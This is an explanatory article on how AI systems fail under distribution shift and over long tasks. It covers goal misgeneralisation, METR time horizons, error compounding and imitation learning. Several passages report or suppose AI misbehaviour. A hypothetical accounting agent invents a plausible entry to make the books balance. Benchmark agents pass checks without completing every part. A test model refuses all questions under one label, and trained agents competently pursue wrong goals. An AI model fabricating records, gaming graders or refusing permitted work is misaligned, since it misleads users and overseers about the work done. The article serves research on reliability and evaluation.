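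Software that looks for diabetic eye disease showed a similar pattern. Ten versions differed only in their random start at the last stage of training, but their accuracy varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set.

Models that differ only in their random training seed can perform alike in familiar conditions but differently in unfamiliar ones. Gerigk and colleagues trained the robot model π0.5 three times, changing only the seed. They tried to remove shortcuts by making it harder for the model to identify the task from the image alone during training. All three versions did about equally well with the familiar camera positions. With the positions swapped, the method worked for two, but the third still followed the misleading view in about 90% of trials. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*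 (2025) concludes that differences between seeds mean that more evidence is needed to call one model better than another.

If a vendor retrains a model on the same data, its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions may change even if its score on ordinary tests does not. The result of a test under unfamiliar conditions therefore applies only to the particular trained model that was tested.

### Goal misgeneralisation

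In unfamiliar conditions, a system may become less competent, or it may stay competent but do the wrong thing. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralisation. "Goal" here means the outcome the system's behaviour tends to produce, whether or not it has intentions.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of trained agents competently pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. In a video game called CoinRun, the agent was rewarded only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers later placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.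 Reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals.

To find out what the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins spread over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

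A mathematical result shows why a few revealing examples may not be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider a mouse that should find cheese, which is usually in the corner of a maze. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in 1,000. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.1% of the maximum reward, so training that stops within 1% of the best possible average reward may produce that mouse. More generally, the wrong goal can survive whenever the share of revealing situations is no larger than the shortfall at which training stops. The theorem shows only that this can happen, so it is consistent with a 2% share of revealing examples having been enough in CoinRun.

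Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training mazes by regret, the gap between the reward the agent earns and the most it could earn. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so training includes more of those mazes. They proved that an ideal version of this method prevents the problem in the situations it can generate. In their experiments, current versions did better than random selection but still sometimes failed. The method also needs a correct reward in the situations that reveal the problem, which can be hard to specify for unusual cases.

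Researchers have since tested whether developers can predict which goal an agent will pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 small agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in 276 unfamiliar combinations. They gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often. The predictions were correct for about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents' choices depended on the order of training, and goals from an early stage often persisted after training on a different goal.

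Brown and Young also found that shape usually mattered more than colour. In a similar maze, Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more. Their agent had learned to reach a yellow line, and it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The two teams used different mazes and training, and a developer can't safely assume that a pattern found in one system will hold in another.

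Training can improve a model's score under one condition while making its behaviour worse under another. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small language model that sometimes answered and sometimes refused multiple-choice questions under two labels, A and B. They then trained it further, rewarding correct answers under label A only. Accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on identical questions under label B fell from 40% to zero because the model refused them all. The researchers designed the model to fail this way, so the experiment does not estimate how often such failures happen in commercial agents.

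When a system behaves wrongly outside its training conditions, the skills it retains can make the behaviour more harmful and harder to notice. For example, a hypothetical document-editing agent is trained on complete records and rewarded whenever the accounts balance. If receipts are later missing, an unskilled agent might stop with an error message, but a skilled one might invent a plausible entry to make the accounts balance.

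### A limit on the error in new conditions

In 2010 the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error of a model in new conditions. The limit applies to any model from a given family, such as all networks of one design:

error in use ≤ error in training conditions + *D* + λ.

A held-out test estimates the error in training conditions. For any two models in the family, the rate at which their answers differ may change between training conditions and use. *D* is the largest such change for any pair. λ is the lowest sum of error rates in training conditions and in use that any single model in the family can achieve. It is large if no single model can do well in both, as with a model that sees only the traffic light and must turn correctly in San Francisco and New York.

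The proof compares the model with the one that achieves λ. In training conditions, the two models disagree at most as often as the sum of their error rates. In use, they disagree at most *D* more often than in training. Adding the second model's error rate in use gives the limit.

The limit rarely yields a useful number. Calculating λ requires correct answers from the new conditions, and a developer who has enough of those can measure the error directly. *D* depends on the worst pair of models in the family, so it tends to be large for flexible networks. In tests by D'Amour and colleagues, pairs of their ResNet-50 copies gave different answers to 24.5% of ordinary test images and 50.9% of images from ObjectNet, a benchmark that shows the same kinds of object in unusual settings. *D* is therefore at least about 26 percentage points, and the formula could never show that the error on ObjectNet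 is below 26%. That makes it useless to someone who needs to show that a system makes no more than one error in 1,000.

### Reweighting by the density ratio

A developer who knows how the mix of inputs will change can correct for it by giving each example a weight:

*w*(*x*) = *Q*(*x*) / *P*(*x*).

The density ratio is how many times more common an input is in use than in training. If the shift is covariate shift, the average error on examples from training conditions, weighted by this ratio, equals the expected error in use. Training can also use the same weights, so that errors count for more on inputs that are more common in use than in training.

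For system A, rare situations go from 0.1% to 10% of inputs, so each rare example has a weight of 100. Common situations go from 99.9% to 90%, so each common example has a weight of about 0.9. The weighted error is 0.999 × 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.001 × 100 × 20%, or about 2.1%, as before. Real inputs are seldom labeled as common or rare, so developers usually estimate the weights by training a second model to distinguish inputs from the original and new conditions. This requires inputs from the new conditions, but not the correct answers for them.

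Large weights make the estimate unstable. In a test of 10,000 cases, ten of them rare, each error on a rare case adds one percentage point to the estimated error rate. A tester who happened to see no errors on the rare cases would report 0.09%, and one who saw four would report about 4.1%.

Where the training data contain no examples of a situation, *P*(*x*) is zero and the ratio is undefined, so reweighting the existing examples cannot make up for the missing ones. Suppose that 1% of the situations in use are of a new kind and the other 99% have an error rate of 2.1%. The overall error rate could be anywhere from about 2.1% to 3.1%, depending on how often the system fails in the new situations. Reweighting would not have helped in the robot experiments either, because the swapped pairings never occurred in training. The results improved only with new recordings or a change to the training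 method.

### How far broad pretraining and scale help

Many systems now start from a pretrained model, which has already learned from a very large and varied dataset. Pretraining has reduced many performance losses under covariate shift, because a situation missing from a small dataset may be common in a large one.

In an early test, D'Amour and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and a larger network pretrained on JFT-300M, a far bigger image collection. Each row shows average accuracy.

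| Test images | ResNet-50 | Larger network with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 55.5% |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 46.2% |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% | 52.0% |

Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 56 percentage points and the larger network's by 31. The larger network was also trained on more data, so the comparison can't show whether size, data or both helped. The larger network also remained underspecified. The standard deviation in accuracy across its copies was 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, against 0.09 on ordinary images.

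The robot experiments from 2026 had more mixed results. Gerigk and colleagues used a simulation in which the background colour indicated the task, then swapped the colours so that they indicated the wrong one. SmolVLA, which had been pretrained on robot movements, followed the misleading background in none of the swapped trials, while a version whose movement component had not been pretrained followed it in all of them. But the pretrained version still completed only 5% of those trials, and π0 and π0.5, which are larger and also pretrained, followed the background every time. Gerigk and colleagues did not test π0.7, a later model from Physical Intelligence that uses broader data and other changes to improve performance in new conditions.

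Scale helps less with concept shift, because more data from the old conditions can't reveal a rule that has changed. An agent built on a language model may still adapt if someone puts the new rule in its instructions and the agent follows it reliably.

Later training can also undo some of the benefit of broad pretraining. After further training on two tasks with a misleading cue, the broadly pretrained π0.5 ignored its instructions in every swapped trial. A company that adapts a general model with a few hundred of its own documents could create the same problem if, for example, all the invoices from one supplier happen to belong in one category. It would need to test the adapted model on invoices that break this pattern, because the original model's results would not show the fault.

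## Working out the failure rate of a whole task from that of a step

An error rate per step does not show how often a whole task will fail, even if it was measured under the right conditions. If the document-editing agent makes 500 edits to a year's accounts and one wrong edit spoils the total, its user needs to know the chance of 500 correct edits in a row. The usual first estimate is the product of the steps' success rates. Real systems often break the assumptions behind this estimate, and the true success rate can then be much higher or lower.

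### The independence baseline

Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that each step succeeds with probability *p*, that success at one step has no bearing on success at another, and that any error makes the task fail. The chance that the whole task succeeds is then

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ.

This prediction is the independence baseline. At 99% per step, it falls below one half at 69 steps.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
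|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

For the same chance of success, a task with ten times as many steps needs about a tenth of the error rate per step. To complete a task of *n* steps with probability *s*, an agent needs a success rate per step of *p* = *s*^(1/*n*). For 99% success over 500 edits, the error rate must be about 0.002%, or one wrong edit in 50,000. An agent that gets one edit in 1,000 wrong would finish the accounts correctly only 61% of the time.

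Steps are rarely equally hard, so a more careful calculation multiplies their separate success rates. If 99 steps succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 80% of the time, the baseline success rate for the whole task is 72%. Improving the weak step to 99.9% would raise it to 90%, while making the other 99 steps perfect would raise it only to 80%.

The baseline treats every error as fatal, so it underestimates the success rate of an agent that notices and undoes its errors in time, but it overestimates the rate for an agent whose errors make later errors more likely. It also assumes that errors have no shared cause.

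### Errors with a shared cause

Errors in the same run often have a shared cause. An agent that misreads the client's instructions may put every payment in the wrong category, and one that reads them correctly may make no errors. For a given average error rate, this clustering makes an error-free run more likely. In every row of this table, the average error rate is 1% per step and each run has 100 steps.

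| How the errors fall | Runs without an error |
|---|---|
| Exactly one in every run | 0% |
| Independently | 37% |
| A 2% error rate in half of the runs and none in the rest | 57% |
| Every step wrong in one run out of 100, none in the rest | 99% |

An error rate of 1% per step is therefore compatible with almost any success rate for the whole task. The chance of at least one error is no lower than the error rate of the worst step and no higher than the sum of all the steps' error rates, however the errors cluster. If each of 500 edits has an error rate of 0.002%, at most 1% of runs will contain an error. But the tester must measure those rates during whole tasks, because an edit may go wrong more often as the 400th in a task than on its own.

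The drawback of clustering is that the shared cause, when it occurs, produces many errors at once. A second attempt or a backup may then fail for the same reason, as Ariane 5's two identical units did.

Some research on agents gets the direction of this effect wrong. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that positively correlated errors make long tasks fail more often than the baseline predicts. Their appendix considers a task of *T* steps with an error rate of ε per step. The covariance of the errors at any two steps, which is the chance of both errors minus the product of their separate chances, is ρε². They then state that

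chance of no errors ≤ exp(−ε*T* − ρε²*T*(*T* − 1)/2).

The last row of the table, where ε is 0.01 and *T* is 100, is a counterexample to the formula. Two steps are both wrong in 1% of runs, so the covariance is 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0099, and ρ is 99. The formula then puts the chance of an error-free run below 1 in 10²¹, although the actual chance is 99%. The formula also fails if ρ is read as an ordinary correlation coefficient, which cannot exceed 1, because the limit would still be only 22%.

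The derivation correctly starts from the fact that correlation between errors increases the variance of the number of errors per run. But if the average stays the same, the variance rises because errors are concentrated in fewer runs, which leaves more runs with none. For two steps, the chance that both succeed is exactly (1 − ε)² plus the covariance, so a positive covariance raises it. Correlation also raises the chance of success in longer tasks when a shared cause sets the error rate for a whole run and the steps are otherwise independent.

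The mistake affects the advice of Khanal and colleagues, who prioritise reducing the correlation between errors over reducing the error rate. If the error rate stayed the same, reducing the correlation would lower the share of error-free runs for the system in the table from 99% towards 37%. Removing the shared cause of the errors would help, but only because it would also lower the error rate.

They also recommend splitting long tasks into short segments. DeepSeek V3, one of the ten open models they tested, succeeded on 92.9% of tasks that take a person up to five minutes and 79.8% of those that take at least two hours. They estimate that splitting a very long task into independent short ones would move its success rate towards 92.9%. But the whole task succeeds only if every segment does, so without checks its success rate would be about 80% with three segments, roughly the same as without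 splitting, and 74% with four, which is worse. The rate would approach 92.9% only if someone checked each segment and repeated the failed ones.

The measurements do not depend on the faulty bound. Khanal and colleagues report that success fell faster than the baseline for most models, but the comparison depends on how one measures task length. A two-hour task lasts as long as 24 five-minute tasks, and 0.929²⁴ is 17%, far below the 79.8% that DeepSeek V3 achieved.

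### Time horizons and a constant hazard rate

An agent's task is hard to measure in steps, because one agent may fix a bug with a single command and another may need thirty. METR, a research nonprofit, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The agent usually works several times faster than the person.

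METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is a coherent piece of work that cannot easily be split among several people, so METR would count 500 separate invoices as 500 short tasks. A customer who needs all 500 to be right still has to multiply the success rates for the individual invoices to estimate the chance of that.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's early results. Suppose that the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next minute of a task given no failure so far, is a constant *h*. The chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes is then

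*S*(*t*) = exp(−*ht*) = 0.5^(*t*/*T*),

where *T* is the 50% horizon. This is the independence baseline with minutes of human work in place of steps. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon for any other success rate *q* is

*T* × ln *q* / ln 0.5.

The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have a 99% horizon of about seven minutes.

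Ord found that this curve fitted the agents' results roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that dataset, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, compared with a predicted 0.32, and the difference is within the margin of error.

A constant hazard rate fit people's results less well. People succeeded at about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would then predict about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. Pooling people of different ability could also produce this pattern.

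### A hazard rate that falls with task length

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the constant rate after another researcher had fitted a more general curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*c*)^*k*) = 0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*k*).

Here *c* sets the time scale and *k* sets how the hazard rate changes. A *k* of 1 gives the constant rate again, while a *k* below 1 means that the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. The horizon for a success rate *q* becomes

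*T* × (ln *q* / ln 0.5)^(1/*k*).

A curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well, so a better fit alone would have been weak evidence. Ord was convinced because *k* was below 1 for every model, by a statistically significant margin. It was about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the hazard rate falls by about a quarter each time the elapsed length doubles. Newer models had lower hazard rates at every length, but *k* had hardly changed.

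For a given 50% horizon, a lower *k* raises the chance of success on tasks longer than that horizon and reduces it on shorter ones. Suppose an agent with a *k* of 0.6 and a person with a *k* of 0.37 both have a 50% horizon of eight hours. On a 32-hour task, the formula gives the agent a 20% chance of success and the person 31%. On a one-minute task, it gives the agent 98% and the person 93%. The agent's 99% horizon is about 25 seconds, compared with about seven minutes if its *k* were 1.

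This fit does not show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. METR's data record whether the agent completed each task, and the curve compares short tasks with long ones, so it can't show when in a run the agent went wrong. Ord had already noted in 2025 that a mixture of easier and harder tasks could look like a falling hazard rate even if the rate were constant within every task. For example, suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour on half its tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It would complete 36% of eight-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. Someone who saw only the eight-hour result and assumed a constant rate would predict 13% for the 16-hour tasks.

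There is good evidence of such a mixture. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If task length alone determined its chance of success, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them.

The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, estimating separately how hard each task was for the models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily with length outside that range. Under a constant hazard rate, a model with a 90% success rate on 2-minute tasks would have a 21% success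 rate on 30-minute tasks. Their statistical model also allows for correlation between a model's repeated runs of the same task, because difficulty and ability do not fully explain which tasks a model can do. Ten runs of one task therefore give less information than single runs of ten different tasks.

### Why results near 50% do not reveal the 99% horizon

METR uses a logistic curve, which in this notation is *S*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*T*)^*b*), where *b* sets the steepness. The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours. The Weibull curve uses *k* = 0.6, and the logistic curve uses *b* = 0.83 so that the two are equally steep at eight hours.

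| Curve | 4-hour task | 8-hour task | 16-hour task | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 71% | 50% | 25% | 2.6 hours | 7 minutes |
| Weibull | 63% | 50% | 35% | 1.2 hours | 25 seconds |
| Logistic | 64% | 50% | 36% | 1.5 hours | 2 minutes |

At 4 and 16 hours the Weibull and logistic curves differ by about one percentage point, which is too small to detect with a few hundred tasks, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of more than four. Ord reports that in the fits to METR's data, the Weibull curve gave a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic one, although the logistic curve fitted slightly better overall. Ord slightly favours the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible before seeing the data, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

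Only results on very short tasks could distinguish these curves well. On one-minute tasks, the Weibull curve in the table predicts failure in 1.7% of runs and the logistic curve in 0.6%. But rare failures on easy tasks are hard to interpret. If 2% of the tasks contain a mistake that makes them impossible, a perfect agent will score 98% and appear to have no 99% horizon. METR does not report 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and would be very sensitive to broken tasks and choices of method.

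To find out whether a system can do a particular job with 99% success, it is better to run that job, or short jobs like it, many times than to calculate the success rate from a published 50% horizon.

### METR's latest estimates and their limits

Even the 50% horizons have become hard to measure, because the best models can now do most of the tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In March, after correcting a mistake in its calculations, it put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its collection of tasks.

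The estimate also depends on the method. In March 2026 METR found that reasonable alternatives to its curve changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Counting only the tasks METR had kept private lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 7. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Surprisingly, this improvement lowered its estimated 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, though it almost doubled its 80% horizon to over two hours. A logistic curve has almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few real failures there make the whole fitted curve flatter. The flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which is why the model's failures on short tasks had raised its estimated 50% horizon.

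The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) includes the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, and this raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. However, the horizons' doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the rate of progress is better established than the horizon of any one model.

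That progress has continued. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, presents METR's newest evaluations and describes capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the update, cites the technology news site The Information as reporting that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that corresponds to a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon would be about 35 minutes at a constant hazard rate and about two minutes for a Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6. That value of *k* comes from older models, so the second figure is only a rough guide.

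### A comparison on 20-part tasks

METR's tasks do not have a success rate for each step, so they cannot be used to test the independence baseline directly. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) designed tasks that allow this test. The researchers work at Postman, which makes software for developing and testing APIs, the interfaces that programs use to send requests to one another. They built 13 simulated online services, each with a series of jobs. In one job, a nightly data transfer fails because an access token has expired. The agent has to renew the token, fetch the current reading from the right address and return its value and reference number.

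Each job exists both as a separate task and as part of a chain of up to 20 jobs in the same simulated service. To pass, an agent has to leave the service in the right state and return the right answer. Wan and colleagues ran each task five times on each of 19 models, for a total of over 44,000 runs.

The models succeeded in 92.9% of runs on single jobs. In the nine services that Wan and colleagues used for this comparison, the models succeeded in 74.4% of runs on 20-part chains. The researchers predicted the success rate for chains by multiplying each model's success rates on the separate jobs within each service, then pooling the results. The prediction for 20-part chains was 41.4%, 33 percentage points too low. For two-part chains, the prediction was 84.3% and the actual rate was 84.4%.

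The order of the calculation matters. Averaging the success rates first and then raising the result to the 20th power gives only 23% (0.929²⁰). Part of the difference is because averaging first removes the variation between models and services, and that variation makes an error-free run more likely.

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining gap. One is that a model that succeeds at a service's early jobs tends to succeed at its later ones, so failures are correlated. The other is that the grader checks only a chain's final answer, its final state and the earlier results that later jobs depend on, so an agent can pass without completing every part. The median successful run on a 20-part chain used only 14 calls. This could matter a great deal, because a chain of four independent parts, each with a 93% success rate, would succeed 75% of the time. The experiment does not show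 how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

The failures were concentrated in two of the nine services. Across all nine, there were 219 failures in 855 runs on 20-part chains. In 169 of these failures, the agent put the service into the right state but returned a wrong or incomplete answer, and 167 of those came from the same two services. Success rates in the two were 4.2% and 17.9%, which leaves only about 50 failures in 665 runs for the other seven. Their success rate on 20-part chains was therefore about 92%, much the same as on single jobs. The average of 74% describes none of the nine services well, so someone choosing an agent would need to know which kind of service theirs resembles.

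The nine services exclude two in which no model completed a 20-part chain. In those two, the grader checked steps that the instructions did not mention, although a reference solution passed. Wan and colleagues do not determine whether the instructions or the models' abilities caused the failures. With those two services included, the success rate on 20-part chains is 60.9%. Eleven services are too few to rank the models on long chains, since the models' confidence intervals all overlap.

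### The horizon residual

An agent may succeed less often on long tasks only because they contain more steps. The steps may also be harder, or earlier work may make later steps harder, for example by filling the agent's context with irrelevant text. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate the first cause from the others. It compares an agent's success on a whole task with a prediction based on its success on the separate stages, which are parts of the task with checkable results.

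1. Divide the task into stages before any testing, and write down what counts as success at each one. Fix the state of the files, the visible history, the information and the budget with which each stage begins.
2. Run the agent on each stage from a saved starting point at which the earlier stages are complete and correct. Use the same model, prompt, tools and memory as in the whole task, and record the share of successful runs.
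3. Multiply these success rates to get the expected success rate for the task. For a collection of different tasks, do this for each task first and then average. If the agent can retry or choose between routes, simulate the task instead of multiplying.
4. Run the agent on the whole task from the beginning, without repairing its work on the way, and record the observed success rate.
5. Calculate the horizon residual, ln(expected success rate / observed success rate).
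6. Change one thing, such as clearing the agent's history between stages, and repeat the comparison.
7. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable ways of dividing the task, and rely on the sign of the residual only if it stays the same.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a coding agent that has to make four repairs and succeeds at each 80% of the time when tested separately. The expected success rate for the whole task is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the agent completes all four repairs only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. That success rate is about a quarter of the expected rate, so the number of repairs can't fully explain the failures. A success rate of 41% would have given a residual of zero and no reason to look for a special weakness on long tasks.

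A negative residual means the agent did better than expected. The APIFlow-Bench figures give ln(0.414/0.744), or about −0.59, but because the benchmark grades selectively, the two rates do not measure quite the same thing.

The tester can also use the residual to find where the problem appears. If the tester records success at each stage during whole-task runs, the residual is the sum of ln(separate success rate / success rate within the whole task) over the stages. In the example, the four terms might be 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The third term means that success at that repair fell from 80% to about 44%, so that repair is a sensible place to investigate first, although an earlier one may have caused the drop.

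Peng and colleagues cite a set of very long software tasks in which the agent's system sometimes shortened its history partway through a run. None of the 71 runs in which this happened succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Shortening the history may have caused failures, or runs that were already going badly may have lasted long enough to need it. Only an experiment that changes the history and holds everything else fixed could distinguish between these explanations.

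A useful residual also needs enough whole-task runs. For independent runs, its variance is approximately

Σ (1 − *qᵢ*)/(*mᵢqᵢ*) + (1 − *P*)/(*m₀P*),

where *qᵢ* is the success rate at stage *i* over *mᵢ* runs, and *P* is the observed success rate over *m₀* whole-task runs. With 50 runs of each repair and 50 of the whole task, the variance in the example is 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20. The 95% interval for the residual runs from about 0.5 to 2.3, so the agent's success rate is between 1.7 and 10 times lower than expected. Nine-tenths of the variance comes from the whole-task runs, and extra testing should go there first. If runs share tasks or starting points, the true uncertainty is probably larger.

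The method works best for software, where a tester can save an exact starting point and check each result automatically. It is least informative when the expected success rate is close to zero. If each stage succeeds 80% of the time, a task with 20 stages has an expected success rate of about 1%, so a tester who saw 50 failures in 50 runs would learn almost nothing about whether the length of the task had made its stages harder.

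## When one error makes the next more likely

A system's error early in a task can cause a distribution shift that makes later errors more likely. Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of careful drivers, who stay near the middle of the lane. If the car drifts towards the edge, its cameras show a view that is rare in those recordings. Another steering error is then more likely, and may take the car further out. Similarly, an agent that puts one payment in the wrong category may later have to balance accounts that no longer add up.

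### Quadratic growth in imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the loss from such a system's errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose that a task has *n* steps, and that the system makes an error with probability ε at each step as long as it is in situations the expert would visit. After its first error it is lost, and every remaining step is bad. A first error at step *t* then produces *n* − *t* + 1 bad steps, and its probability is at most ε. Adding up over all the steps gives

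expected bad steps ≤ ε × (*n* + (*n* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*n*(*n* + 1)/2 ≈ ½ε*n*².

Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each step of a 100-step task. If it never recovers from its first error, it will take about 5 bad steps on average. If it recovers immediately after each error, the average is 0.1, which is the error rate multiplied by the number of steps. Doubling the task to 200 steps roughly quadruples the first average and doubles the second.

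Both systems have the same independence baseline, because about 90% of their runs contain no error. They differ in how much goes wrong in the other 10%. This difference matters little if one error ruins the task, but it matters a lot if each bad step does its own harm, such as another payment to the wrong supplier.

Ross and Bagnell's general limit is ε*n*², twice the figure above, because ε is an average and the errors may all come early. A system that makes an error on the first step in 10% of runs, and never otherwise, also has an average error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps, but it takes 10 bad steps per run on average.

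### How DAgger changes the training data

More recordings of the expert help little, because the expert rarely gets into the situations that follow an error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method that deliberately collects data from those situations.

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first version of the system on the recordings.
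2. Let the system do the task, and have the expert label each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there.
3. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, and train a new version on the whole collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the version that does best in validation.

The researchers tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. With ordinary imitation of a human player, extra laps of data brought no improvement because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. They also tested it on a Super Mario game, where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The system trained by ordinary imitation often got stuck against obstacles, where it had no example to follow, and DAgger supplied those examples.

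Ross and colleagues proved that the expected cost then grows in proportion to *n*. If one wrong action adds at most *u* to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is about *u*ε*n*, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the system itself reaches. The guarantee is useful only if *u* is small, so it doesn't help when the expert can't recover from a single error, such as driving off a cliff. DAgger also requires an expert who can label thousands of unusual situations, and it requires letting a half-trained system make errors, which is much easier in a simulator than on a public road.

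### When the growth is slower, and when it is exponential

Ordinary imitation can do better than the quadratic formula suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the cost grows only in proportion to the length under four conditions:

- Training uses the logarithmic loss, which rewards the system for giving a high probability to the expert's action. Developers of language models commonly use it.
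- The expert always takes the same action in the same situation.
- The candidates that training can choose from include one that copies the expert perfectly.
- The system uses the same parameters at every step, so it does not have to learn each step separately.

Let *m* be the number of demonstrations, *N* the number of candidates and *R* the largest possible cost of a run. With probability 1 − δ, the expected extra cost is then at most

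8*R* × ln(2*N*/δ)/*m*.

With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and a δ of 5%, the limit is 1.4% of *R*. If each bad step counts as 1, the limit is 1.4 bad steps in a task of 100 steps and 2.8 in a task of 200.

The proof counts whole runs instead of single steps. Until the system first departs from what the expert would do, it faces the same situations the expert would. The share of runs with a departure is therefore the same whether the expert or the system is in control, so the demonstrations can be used to estimate it. The limit on this share depends on the number of demonstrations, not their length. A run with a departure has at most *n* bad steps, so the limit on expected bad steps grows in proportion to *n* instead of *n*².

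This does not contradict Ross and Bagnell, who hold the error rate per step fixed. That rate can fall as the task gets longer, because a longer demonstration contains more information. The quadratic growth can return if the system has to learn each step separately or if the expert's actions vary. In the second case, the number of demonstrations may have to grow with *n*². Foster and colleagues add that real training may break the third condition, in which case their comparison with methods like DAgger may not hold.

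A robot's steering angle or motor force can take any value in a range, so a system that copies an expert's actions will nearly always be slightly off. Almost every run therefore departs from the expert at once, and counting the runs without a departure doesn't help. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error in use can then be exponentially larger than the error on the expert's data. If a deviation of 0.01 millimetres grows by 10% at each step, it reaches about 14 centimetres after 100 steps.

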